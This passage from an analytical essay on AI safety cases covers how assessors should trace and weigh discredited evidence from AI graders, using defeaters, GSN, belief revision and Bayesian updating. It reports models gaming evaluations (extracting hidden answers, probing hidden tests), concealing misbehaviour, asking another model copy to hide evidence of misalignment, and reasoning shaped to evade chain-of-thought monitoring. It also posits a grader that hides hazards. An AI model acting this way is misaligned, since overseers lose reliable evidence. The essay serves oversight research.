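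Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview may be better than Opus 4.6 at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, but that its ability to do so was still low. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that its monitoring would be reliable in most situations, and it rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for previous models. It admitted that its errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflected a standard of rigour that would be inadequate for more capable models.

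Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the exposure significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intent to misbehave. It also argues that the error should not have happened again. An earlier, separate error had exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's chains of thought had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood Research concedes that Anthropic's risk report relied little on chains of thought, and does not regard these incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work.

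Given that concession, the objection about process seems more important. A safety case assumes that developers trained and tested the system as they describe. The exposure undercuts Mythos Preview's reasoning as evidence, but repeated exposures are direct evidence against the claim that Anthropic's processes reliably prevent them. An assessor could accept everything Anthropic says about Mythos Preview and still have less confidence in the company's account of how it trains models.

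Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random examples of what the reward function received could have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes were exposed, the chance that a random sample of 100 would include none of them is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same sample would almost certainly have missed the earlier error, which affected fewer than 1 in 10,000. Another test is to alter only the chain of thought in an attempt and see whether the reward changes.

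These checks can find the fault, but other evidence is needed to learn whether it did damage. OpenAI looked for such evidence after an automated scan found that AI graders had seen chains of thought during the training of several of its recent models. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards. A general measure of how much the models' reasoning reveals also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that this measure was unaffected.

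Redwood Research judged that this removed about 80% of the extra concern from the fault. The rest comes from effects too narrow for OpenAI's tests to detect. For example, if a model mentioned wanting power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, the model could learn to stop mentioning power while the general measure stayed the same. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed this kind of disclosure at perhaps 3%. OpenAI and Anthropic had both confirmed their faults, but OpenAI had mostly ruled out serious damage, while Anthropic had left the damage uncertain.

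### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In other cases, it put code into its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about a hidden set of tests. METR got three very different results depending on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

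| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest of three figures would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is equivalent to nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the three robust.

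Scoring an attempt in which the model cheated as either a failure or a success assumes something about what it would have done without the shortcut. A failure score underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while a success score treats finding the answer as equivalent to working it out. Discarding these attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

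In a safety case, a low score supports a developer's claim that its model is not capable enough to be dangerous, and METR's standard method gives the lowest score. An assessor who took that 11.3-hour figure at face value would be relying on the assumption most favourable to the developer. Treating 270 hours as a rebutting defeater would be the opposite mistake, because that figure includes tasks the model did not properly solve and lies far beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable.

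METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models at software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so they kept some support after the time-horizon evidence failed. But OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, so that support depends partly on the developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

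METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. A model can do either without trying to deceive anyone, so a high rate of cheating does not establish deception. As separate evidence of deception, METR reports that the model concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught such overt behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse. If later models seemed much better behaved, METR might become more worried, since those models might only have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating would therefore not be enough to restore trust in such a source.

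### From doubt to confirmed defeater

A doubt is a possible defeater that nobody has yet investigated. It becomes a confirmed defeater once somebody shows that the problem is real and affects evidence the safety case uses. Anthropic confirmed that reward code had received chains of thought. The possibility that this exposure taught Mythos Preview to conceal its intentions is still a doubt.

Before a doubt about the AI source can be confirmed or dismissed, someone has to state it in a form that a check could show to be right or wrong. "Model A may be careless" is too vague. "Model A entered passes before it had opened the transcripts" is specific enough for the developer to check in the grading logs. If the logs confirm it, the assessor has a confirmed defeater for those transcripts. If they show that Model A opened and processed every file, she can dismiss the doubt and record why.

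One objection is that anyone could then stall a safety case by inventing doubts. It takes a minute to ask whether the grader was careless, the logs were forged or the proof-checking program has a bug, but it may take weeks to answer. A person with an AI system could produce hundreds of such questions in an afternoon. The five reasons that Bowkis and colleagues give apply to almost any AI research, so a determined critic could nearly always cite them.

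On Pollock's view, a defeater needs support of its own, so an assessor can ask for grounds before she gives a doubt any weight. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for documenting defeaters. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers, mostly on safety cases, and drew up 16 criteria. Several of the defeaters they found were so general that they amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". They argue that nobody can evaluate or answer a challenge presented without its rationale and assumptions, and they cite Rushby's view that a challenge without a defined scope cannot be falsified.

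Their card asks which claim or item of evidence the defeater affects, how it came to light, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and what anyone can do about it. In the invented case, a shortened card might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected evidence | Model A's grades, as support for C1 |
| Description | Model A passed transcripts without reading them |
| Source | Logs from several grading sessions, which show passes entered before Model A had opened the files |
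| Rationale | A grade given without reading a transcript does not depend on what Model B did |
| Assumption | The logs record accurately when Model A opened each file |
| Contributors | Two of the developer's engineers; no automated tools |
| Scope | Confirmed for the sessions examined; not yet checked for the rest |
| Response | Examine the remaining logs |
| Status | Open |

This entry gives the developer something definite to do, and it could be wrong, for instance if the logging software recorded the times incorrectly. Someone who wrote only "AI graders make mistakes" would have little to put under source or scope, and the assessor could record that doubt without holding up the case. General reasons for caution about AI research still help her decide how much checking to ask for, but they are not evidence that anything went wrong with these grades.

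The form also records whether people or automated tools raised the defeater. An AI can be a poor source of doubts as well as of evidence, so an assessor who receives a hundred machine-written objections needs to know what the machine examined.

The status "Open" doesn't show whether a defeater has been confirmed. In one example from Gohar and colleagues, a small drone's sensors disagree in glare or partial cloud, and the drone alternates between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card's status is "Open", even though it records that flight data had confirmed the problem, which appeared in 15% of 100 test missions. Someone who only suspected that glare was a problem could have entered the same status. An assessor would do better to record separately whether the defeater has been confirmed and whether anyone has dealt with it.

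People can still fill in a form dishonestly. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", where people leave out or misclassify serious defeaters, or list minor ones, to make a case look robust. They ask anyone who dismisses a defeater to give reasons, so that reviewers can examine the dismissal. So far they have tried the cards on two case studies, one on drones and one on molecular devices, and they leave user studies for later.

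Some well-founded doubts remain unconfirmed because only the developer has the records that could settle them. When Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's account of its training fault, it found the account very reasonable if it assumed the best about what OpenAI had left out, and not at all convincing if it assumed the worst. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions, but the scale of its training, which Redwood considered the most important missing fact, was commercially sensitive. An outside assessor who can't confirm such a doubt shouldn't call it idle. She should record which evidence would settle it and who has that evidence, so that the developer can't use its own silence to dismiss the doubt.

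## Tracing which claims lose their support

Once the grading logs confirm that Model A skipped transcripts, the assessor still has to determine the status of T, on which the decision to deploy depends. She works upwards from the evidence, reassessing each claim on the way. Robin Bloomfield, Kate Netkachova and John Rushby give rules for this in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*. Under these rules, a claim can be true, false or unsupported, where "unsupported" means that the case does not establish whether the claim is true or false.

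### The three-valued rules

| What the assessor finds | Value of the claim |
|---|---|
| The evidence is in the file | A claim that only describes the evidence is true |
| The evidence is much more probable if the claim is true than if it is false | True |
| The evidence is about equally probable either way | Unsupported |
| The evidence is much less probable if the claim is true than if it is false | False |
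| Every lower claim and side-claim is true | True |
| Any lower claim or side-claim is false or unsupported | Unsupported |
| An ordinary defeater is false | Unchanged |
| An ordinary defeater is true, or nobody has settled it | Unsupported |
| An exact defeater is true, false or unsupported | False, true or unsupported, respectively |

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby usually place two claims above an item of evidence. The lower one describes the evidence, as in "Model A's grades show no violations", and is true as long as the grades are in the file. The upper one, here C1, is what the developer wants to conclude. To judge whether the evidence supports it, they suggest using a measure such as Good's:

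log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

where E is the evidence and C is the claim. Assessors can estimate the probabilities or just use the comparison as a guide. For a transcript that Model A did not read, a pass was equally probable whether or not Model B had broken the rules, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The description of the grades is still true, but C1 is unsupported. (The next section deals with evidence that is only partly discredited.)

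Counter-evidence refutes a claim only if the side-claims about that evidence are true. If a person reads the transcripts and finds prohibited actions in 40 of them, C1 is false, provided that the person can recognise a prohibited action. If Model A had reported the 40 violations instead, C1 would be unsupported, because the assessor has already rejected the side-claim that Model A is a competent grader. A discredited source can neither establish nor refute a claim, though its report may still be a good reason for somebody to check the transcripts.

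An ordinary defeater can target any part of a case, including a claim, an item of evidence or an argument step. If the defeater turns out to be false, the case is unchanged. If it is true, the claim it affects becomes unsupported rather than false, because a defeater need not contradict the claim. For example, "Model A skipped transcripts" does not contradict C1.

An uninvestigated doubt has the same effect on a claim as a confirmed defeater, so an assessor has to check the value of the defeater itself to tell them apart. If the defeater is true, the developer has to revise the argument and perhaps the system, whereas an unsupported defeater still needs investigation. Under these rules, one idle question could make the top claim of a case unsupported. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby can tolerate this because they expect defeaters to be active only while people are developing or reviewing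 a case. A developer can also accept a doubt as a residual risk, with a written justification, and it then counts as false.

An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it targets, and developers use it to argue by elimination. For example, an electrician who has installed a new light can start from the exact defeater "The light is faulty" and rule out every way it could be true. Since the defeater negates the claim that the light works, showing that the defeater is false shows that the claim is true.

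An assessor who confuses the two types can get a badly wrong answer. Suppose she marks "Model A skipped transcripts" as an exact defeater of C1. Under the rules, she must then judge C1 by that defeater alone and disregard the rest of the argument. She would conclude that C1 is false if Model A skipped transcripts, although nobody has found a violation, and that C1 is true if Model A merely opened the files. The exact defeater of C1 is "Model B takes prohibited actions in 0.1% or more of simulated tasks", which the discovery about Model A does not support.

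When they published the rules in May 2024, their software did not yet handle false claims, so an assessor using that version would have had to apply the rules for those claims by hand.

### Why a false claim leaves the one above it unsupported

Each argument step in a case is a conditional. The step to T is that if C1, C2 and C3 are true, then T is true. Concluding that T is false because C1 is false would be a fallacy called denying the antecedent. For example, if it has rained, the street is wet, but a lack of rain doesn't prove that the street is dry, because someone may have washed it.

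In the invented case, C1 could be false and Model B still safe enough to deploy if the access controls would have blocked all 40 prohibited actions on a real company's computers. The developer has lost its argument for T and would need a new argument to show that T is true or that it is false.

T is therefore unsupported whether Model A skipped the transcripts or a person found 40 violations in them. An assessor who reports only the status of the top claim hides whether the case was undercut or contains a refuted claim, so she should also report the value of C1.

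The wording of T can change the result. If the developer defines "safe enough to deploy" as meeting C1, C2 and C3 and nothing else, then T is equivalent to the three claims together, so T is false if C1 is false. Applying the rules does not produce this result automatically, because the software does not interpret what claims mean. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby would have the developer add an exact defeater. They also point out that if a top claim reads "the argument establishes that the system is safe", then "unsupported" has the same practical meaning as "false". A top claim about the system is better because it keeps the two outcomes distinct.

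### The invented case, with one line of argument and with two

C1 is unsupported, but the support for C2 is unaffected because human testers tried to get past the access controls and Model A had no part in their work.

If the proof-checking program is sound, C3 depends on who checked the formal statement of the property. If an engineer checked the statement independently, C3 is still true. If Model A wrote the statement and nobody else examined it, the side-claim that it describes the right property loses its support, and so does C3. In either case, T is unsupported because C1 is unsupported.

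Suppose the developer has a second argument for T. It rests on claim D, which is that Model B works on copies of the company's files and nothing it does reaches the live systems until a person has approved it. Human engineers inspected and tested this arrangement without using Model A. The developer argues that D alone is enough for T, because even a Model B that constantly broke the rules could do no serious harm.

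T is still unsupported under the rules as written. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby say that when a case offers two alternative arguments for a claim, assessors should require both, because the developer includes the second for assessors who dislike the first. If either argument were enough, the developer could leave one unfinished, and those assessors might have no finished argument that they accept. A defeater also overrides any other support for the claim it affects. So even if reliable people had also graded the transcripts, C1 would be unsupported until the developer removed Model A's grades from the argument.

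Pollock's system suggests a different answer. *John Pollock's System* (Koons, 2025) describes a step in a graph of reasoning as undefeated if everything it immediately depends on is undefeated and everything that would defeat it is itself defeated. If the graph represents each argument for T separately, the argument from D has lost no support, so T is still justified.

The three-valued rules are for identifying which parts of a case are still open, while Pollock's are for determining what someone is justified in believing. An assessor can reconcile the two systems by removing the broken line of argument and asking whether she would have accepted T on D alone. If so, T is true once the developer has revised the case. If the developer offered two lines because neither was convincing by itself, T is unsupported.

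That question is easier to answer honestly before anything has gone wrong. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) propose writing into the case what each combination of evidence would establish. In their example of a sorting routine, code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that there are no defects, and adding a formal proof gives high confidence. If someone later discredited the proof, the case would already show that moderate confidence remained. A developer who had written "D alone is sufficient for T" at the start could not be accused of lowering the standard after losing C1.

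The assessor also has to confirm that D is independent. If the people who approve Model B's changes work from summaries that Model A writes, D depends on Model A, and the second line may fail with the first.

### Contraction and revision

Belief revision is the branch of logic that studies how a set of beliefs should change. Its standard theory, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, distinguishes giving up a belief (contraction) from accepting a new one and making the rest consistent with it (revision). Let K be the set of claims that an assessor accepts, including C1. If Model A's grades were the only support for C1, the undercutting defeater calls for the contraction

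K ÷ C1,

which contains neither C1 nor its negation. A sound report of 40 violations calls for a revision by not-C1. This amounts to removing C1 and then adding its negation:

K * not-C1 = (K ÷ C1) + not-C1.

Both operations remove C1, but only revision replaces it. If reliable people had also graded the transcripts and found no violations, the defeater would remove the inference from Model A's grades to C1, and C1 would stay.

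The discovery about Model A also rebuts the side-claim that Model A was a competent grader. A reader who accepted both claims therefore has to replace the side-claim with its negation (revision), but only has to drop C1, without concluding that it is false (contraction).

Under the standard theory, people should give up as little as possible, and K contains everything that follows from its members but no record of which beliefs supported which. Since T does not imply C1, an assessor could give up C1 and keep T without violating the theory. In a safety case that would be a mistake, because her only reasons for accepting T were C1, C2 and C3.

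Logicians can avoid this by working from a belief base, a list of only those beliefs that have support of their own. Here the base contains C1, C2, C3 and the conditional from them to T. After contraction by C1, T no longer follows. After revision by not-C1, neither T nor its negation follows, which agrees with the three-valued rules. If the base also contains D and the conditional from D to T, T follows in both cases.

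### Whether the usual notation can show "unsupported"

Many developers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which claims are "goals" and items of evidence are "solutions". Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby say that GSN treats the elements of an argument as true or refuted and has no value for "unsupported". If so, a developer using GSN could have trouble recording what happened to C1.

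Version 3 of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is still current, according to *Goal structuring notation*, a page from Adelard, which makes a popular GSN tool. The Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, maintains the notation. Its *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) describes the marks that version 3 added. A dashed arrow shows that one element challenges another, and a cross over an element shows that it is defeated. One of the examples is an unresolved challenge, marked with an arrow but no cross, so a diagram can at least show that a claim is in dispute.

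GSN still has no mark for "unsupported" in the sense of the three-valued rules, although *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the working group that maintains GSN, says that an argument may be "valid but unsupported" while a case is incomplete. A related standard, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, is a common format for exchanging cases between software tools. Revision text for it from the Object Management Group (OMG) marks a claim "needsSupport" if further argument has yet to come and "defeated" if counter-evidence or counter-argument has defeated it. The working group's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), written for version 2 of GSN, builds on that format but sets every claim to "asserted", so it uses neither label.

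So the criticism is right about the official marks, but it understates what a diagram can express. Version 3 also allows a cross over the line that connects a claim to its evidence. A developer could record the undercutting defeater by crossing out the line between Model A's grades and C1, and cross out C1 itself only if someone finds too many violations. Readers would still have to work out the effect on T. In the GSN tool that *Dialectic Extension* documents, the user sets both kinds of cross by hand.

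### Kelly and McDermid's procedure

The three-valued rules say what value each claim should have. A developer also needs a routine for finding the affected claims and repairing the case. In 1999, Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, proposed one for cases drawn in GSN. It has a damage phase, which covers the first three steps below, and a recovery phase:

1. Recognise that something has challenged the case.
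2. Express the challenge as a challenge to particular requirements, evidence or context in the diagram.
3. Follow the links from those elements to find what else the challenge could affect.
4. Decide how to recover.
5. Repair the argument, starting from the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

A repair may damage another part of the case, so a developer may have to go through the steps several times.

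Their worked example resembles the problem of a discredited source. A nuclear reactor's shutdown system must respond in under 5 seconds. One argument that it does uses a software tool that analyses the program's code and puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds. Another uses tests, in which the slowest response was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then find a flaw in the analysis tool and trace the damage from the tool's results to the claim about the worst path through the code, then to the 2.7-second claim, and finally to the 5-second requirement.

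The tests still support the requirement there, with a comfortable margin. Kelly and McDermid say the developer could accept the damage, though the remaining argument would be weaker, or postpone the repair. They think the best option is probably to correct the tool and rerun the analysis, since nothing else was wrong with that argument. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would have to restate the lower claim, but the 5-second requirement would still be met. The engineers would also have to preserve an assumption about how long each instruction takes, which both the old and new analyses depend on.

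A challenge to context can affect more claims than a challenge to evidence. In GSN, context such as a definition or an operating limit applies to the claim it is attached to and to everything below that claim. Suppose Model A had also written the list of prohibited actions, and the list applied to the whole case. Human testers would still have produced the evidence for C2, but they would have tested only the actions on the list. A challenge to the list would therefore affect C2, which the skipped transcripts did not affect.

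The procedure is deliberately pessimistic in that it finds every element a challenge could affect, and an engineer then decides which ones it does affect. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reasons for each decision that an element is unaffected, because wrongly ruling one out can hide much of the damage. For C3, the engineer might write "unaffected: an engineer wrote the formal statement, and the proof checker does not rely on Model A". *Safety Case Maintenance*, a later systematic review, reports that existing methods still flag more elements than a change affects, and that people in industry still do the work by hand. If an AI source contributed to hundreds of items, engineers could have a great deal to check.

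### How far suspicion spreads

A diagram of the argument does not show every dependency. In Kelly and McDermid's example, a study of how components fail supplies figures for a separate analysis of how failures combine. An error in the study affects the analysis even if no line in the diagram connects them. Kelly and McDermid say that engineers must work out such effects before they trace the argument. They also recommend using different kinds of evidence to reduce the risk of a common-mode failure, where one fault undermines several pieces of evidence at once.

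AI sources make hidden dependencies of this type more likely, because one model, or several closely related models, may have worked on many parts of a case. The cause of the failure is the most useful guide to which parts an assessor should suspect, since the same cause could have spoiled other work. Each of the three explanations for the skipped transcripts casts doubt on different parts of the case.

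| | The software cut off long transcripts | Model A learned that a quick pass scores well | Model A was trying to get Model B deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tasks | Anything with long inputs that went through the same software | Reviews and checks where a favourable answer takes little effort | Anything that could affect the decision on Model B |
| Dates | While the faulty software was in use | As long as that version of Model A has existed | Whenever Model A could tell what its work was for |
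| Other models | Any model that received its inputs through the software | Models trained from Model A or with the same reward function | Models trained from Model A, and any others with evidence of the same aim |

When one piece of Model A's work is discredited, the first other work to become suspect is work of the same kind that it did under the same conditions. Its other kinds of work become suspect only if the same cause could have affected them. Work is not suspect if a check that doesn't rely on Model A would have caught the problem, which is why the proof can survive even if Model A was acting deliberately.

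The AI's evidence is suspect from the time the fault began, which may be long before anyone noticed it. If the developer doesn't know when that was, the assessor should treat as suspect everything since the last independent check that would have revealed the fault. For example, a human review of 200 randomly chosen grades in March could clear the earlier work if the reviewers compared the grades with the transcripts and the conditions had not changed.

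An assessor who finds a fault in one version of a model has a reason to test the next version for it, but should not assume that it occurs there at the same rate. A single fault in a developer's training process can affect several models, as Anthropic's reward-code error did. But bad behaviour can also become much rarer from one version to the next, as it did in Anthropic's sandbox test of its Mythos models.

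**Shared weights or training data.** If one model began as a copy of another's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), it may have inherited the other's habits. Shared training data is usually a weaker connection, because leading models probably have so much public text in common that discrediting one on that basis would discredit nearly all of them. The assessor should ask whether what the models share could have caused the fault. Model A's habit of skipping transcripts is unlikely to come from public text and more likely to come from a reward function that gave full marks for passing transcripts it hadn't read. Until someone tests the related model, a shared cause only raises doubt about its work. But the assessor should not treat its agreement with Model A as independent confirmation, since the two may share blind spots.

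**Other safety cases.** Every case that uses Model A's grades as evidence of good behaviour has the same defeater, even if a different company wrote it. Assessors can easily miss this when they treat the shared material as settled. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that widely accepted theories, such as an account of what a particular kind of software test can show, could serve as "pre-certified" parts of many cases, and assessors would generally not need to examine them again. This saves work, but someone then has to keep a list of the cases that use each part and tell the owners of those cases when the part fails. In AI, a defeater for the evidence behind the risk rating in Anthropic's August report would also affect the Opus 5.5 system card, which reuses the rating.

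The effect on each case depends on the claim. Another team might have used the same 10,000 transcripts to show how long Model B takes to finish a task. If the times came from the computer's clock, Model A's failure to read the transcripts does not affect them.

If the developer cannot yet tell which explanation is right, the assessor should list everything that any plausible explanation would affect, and remove items as the developer rules explanations out. Under the three-valued rules, each doubt on that list leaves a claim unsupported, so the developer has good reason to find the cause quickly. Checking whether the software cut off long transcripts might take an afternoon. If the cutoff explains all the skipped transcripts, most of Model A's other work is no longer suspect.

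## Calculating how far confidence should fall

Under the three-valued rules, C1 becomes unsupported once the assessor confirms from the logs that Model A skipped transcripts, whether she now thinks C1 is fairly likely or very unlikely to be true. She may need to know how likely it is, for example to decide which of several damaged claims to investigate first. Pollock opposed treating the strength of an argument as a probability, but Verheij argues in *Arguments and Their Strength* that probability theory can meet Pollock's concerns, and gives a probabilistic account of reasons and defeaters.

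### What a sound report is worth

A report's likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. To update her confidence in the claim, an assessor converts that confidence into odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false), multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

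Suppose the assessor had 0.60 confidence in C1 before seeing any of Model A's grades, based on how similar agents have behaved. For simplicity, we can treat the 10,000 grades as a single report of "safe". A sound grader would report "safe" 95% of the time if C1 is true and 10% of the time if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5.

- Odds before the report: 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5
- Odds after the report: 1.5 × 9.5 = 14.25
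- Confidence after the report: 14.25 / 15.25 = 0.93

The 10% is far higher than the 1 in 22,000 chance that a set of 10,000 transcripts would be clean if Model B broke the rules in 0.1% of tasks, because that calculation assumed a grader that never misses a violation. A grader that does not recognise some type of violation will miss it in every transcript, so more transcripts will not help.

Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Bloomfield and Rushby trace it to codebreaking by Good and Turing during the Second World War, and show that it equals the change in the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, the sound report adds 0.978 to the log odds, raising them from 0.176 to 1.154. If the assessor later finds that the report was worthless, she subtracts the 0.978.

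They also warn that high confidence in a claim doesn't mean the evidence strongly supports it, because the confidence may have been high to begin with. Strong evidence can also leave confidence low. In one of their examples, 1% of a population has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 10, slightly better than Model A's. Yet someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease, while people asked to estimate that chance answer 85% on average. A developer who says its grader is "95% accurate" has therefore not told the assessor how confident to be in the claim.

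### A source that is worthless, or might be

If Model A reports "safe" whatever the transcripts contain, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the assessor's confidence returns to 0.60. Zero confidence would mean she was certain that Model B breaks the rules too often, but she has learned nothing about how often it does. An assessor who had started at 0.30 would have reached 0.80 on a sound report and would now return to 0.30.

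The assessor has to check that the starting figure did not depend on Model A. If 0.60 was partly based on a pilot study that Model A had also graded, she needs to work out what her confidence would have been without the pilot. Otherwise Model A's grading will still affect the result through the starting figure, even after she removes its report from the calculation.

Often the assessor only suspects that a source is worthless. Say there is a 20% chance that Model A reports "safe" regardless and an 80% chance that it is the sound grader described above. Then:

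- Probability of "safe" if C1 is true: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.96
- Probability of "safe" if C1 is false: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28
- Likelihood ratio: 0.96 / 0.28 = 3.4
- Confidence in C1: 0.84

The assessor can also take a weighted average of 0.93 and 0.60, provided the weights account for the "safe" report. A grader that always reports "safe" is more likely to have produced this report than a sound one, so she should raise her suspicion from 20% to about 29%. With those weights, the average is also 0.84. Weighting by the original 80% and 20% gives 0.87, which is slightly too high. If her 20% came from the grading logs and already took the report into account, 0.87 would be correct, so she needs to know whether her estimate includes the report.

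Knowing that Model A skipped some transcripts is different from suspecting that it skipped them all. If the logs show that it read 3,000 properly and found no violations, those 3,000 are still evidence. If the grader misses nothing and the true violation rate is 0.1%, the chance of a clean result from 3,000 tasks is about 1 in 20. This is much weaker evidence than 1 in 22,000, but still useful. The calculation holds only if the transcripts that Model A read resemble the ones it skipped. If it skipped the longest ones, and long tasks give Model B more opportunities to break a rule, the 3,000 could be clean even though C1 is false.

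### Models of an unreliable instrument

The 20% calculation is a special case of a model that philosophers of science have studied in detail. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, consider a scientist who tests a hypothesis with an instrument that may or may not work. The hypothesis makes some observable consequence more likely, and the instrument reports whether that consequence holds. If the instrument is reliable, its report is always right. If it is unreliable, it is a randomizer, whose report has nothing to do with the facts. After a positive report, the probability of the hypothesis is

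h(pr + a(1 − r)) / [(hp + (1 − h)q)r + a(1 − r)],

where h is the probability of the hypothesis beforehand, p and q are the probabilities of the consequence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, r is the probability that the instrument is reliable, and a is the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report. With h, r and a at 1/2, p at 3/4 and q at 1/4, one positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 1/2 to 5/8.

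For Model A, the consequence is that a competent reader would find the transcripts clean. With h = 0.60, p = 0.95, q = 0.10 and r = 0.80, the posterior probability of the hypothesis is 0.84 when a = 1, the limiting case of a grader that always reports "safe". *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) contrasts the randomizer with a model by Claveau, in which an unreliable instrument has a deterministic bias, as Model A would if it passed everything. In both models, an unreliable instrument's report is irrelevant to the hypothesis.

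If the assessor is certain that the grader is unreliable, the kind of unreliability makes no difference, because r is 0 and her confidence returns to h for any value of a. The kind matters when she only suspects that the grader is unreliable. If she suspects that Model A grades by flipping a coin, a is 1/2 and her confidence should be 0.88 instead of 0.84. A coin-flipping grader would have reported "unsafe" half the time, so a report of "safe" is weaker evidence that Model A is one.

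The same difference determines whether running Model A again is worthwhile. Bovens and Hartmann prove that a further positive report from the same instrument about the same consequence always adds some confirmation. With the coin-flipping grader, a second "safe" would raise her confidence from 0.88 to 0.90, because an unreliable grader would have had to get the same result twice by luck. The gain disappears as *a* approaches 1, so if the suspicion is that Model A passes everything, a developer adds no confirmation by producing ten more passes.

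If a second grader also has a 20% chance of being worthless, and its faults are independent of Model A's, its agreement raises the assessor's confidence from 0.84 to 0.91. It also makes a discredited report harder to undo. The second report multiplied the odds by only about 2, because Model A had already supplied much of the same information. If Model A then turns out to be worthless, an assessor who starts from 0.60 and applies that factor of 2 will arrive at 0.75. The correct answer is 0.84, because the second report is now the only one and should multiply the odds by the full 3.4, as the first report did. Bloomfield and Rushby derive that additional evidence supports a claim most when it would be surprising given the earlier evidence alone, but unsurprising if the claim were also true. The assessor therefore has to recalculate from the remaining evidence once the earlier evidence is gone.

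All of this depends on Bovens and Hartmann's stated assumption that, before the instrument has given a report, learning whether it is reliable does not change the probability of the hypothesis. This is the probabilistic form of the test for new discoveries, in which the assessor supposes that the source had never reported. If the assumption holds and an unreliable source is merely uninformative, discrediting the source can return confidence to its starting point but not lower it further.

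### Sources that count against their own claims

A "safe" report from an unreliable source can lower confidence in the claim it appears to support. Suppose Model A hides real hazards. If C1 is false, it reports "safe" 90% of the time because it covers up violations. If C1 is true, it has nothing to hide, but it reports "safe" only 60% of the time because it flags a few harmless oddities to look diligent. The likelihood ratio for a "safe" report is therefore 0.60 / 0.90, or two-thirds. The report reduces the odds of C1 from 1.5 to 1.0, so confidence falls from 0.60, where it would have stayed without Model A's grading, to 0.50.

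A "safe" report from Model A counts against C1 only if Model A is more likely to give it when C1 is false than when C1 is true. If Model A reported "safe" whether or not there were violations, confidence would fall to 0.60 and no further. An assessor who wants to treat a source's assurances as evidence against safety therefore needs evidence of how the source behaves when nothing is wrong, as well as evidence that it conceals violations.

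This is an exception to the test for new discoveries. If Model A had never reported, learning that it hides hazards would be no reason to think C1 false, so the discovery is at most undercutting by that test. Yet the discovery and the report together lower confidence below where it started, because the discovery turns the report into evidence against C1. An assessor who suspects deceit should therefore also ask whether the source would have been more likely to give this report if the claim were false than if it were true.

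With the figures above, Model A's "safe" counts against C1 only if she is more than 74% sure that Model A hides hazards, assuming the only alternative is that it is a sound grader. At 20%, the report still supports C1 with a likelihood ratio of 3.4, almost exactly as much as when the worry was that Model A might pass everything.

The assessor also should not infer the deceit from the report itself. Suppose two assessors both think there is a 20% chance that Model A hides hazards, but one starts with 0.60 confidence in C1 and the other with 0.10. After the same report of "safe", the first should raise her estimate that Model A hides hazards to 23%, and the second to 54%. Both have reasoned correctly from their starting points, but the second now thinks Model A is probably deceptive mainly because its report conflicted with her view of C1. Evidence about Model A that does not depend on C1,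 such as a transcript in which it identified a violation and then passed the task, would bring their estimates much closer together.

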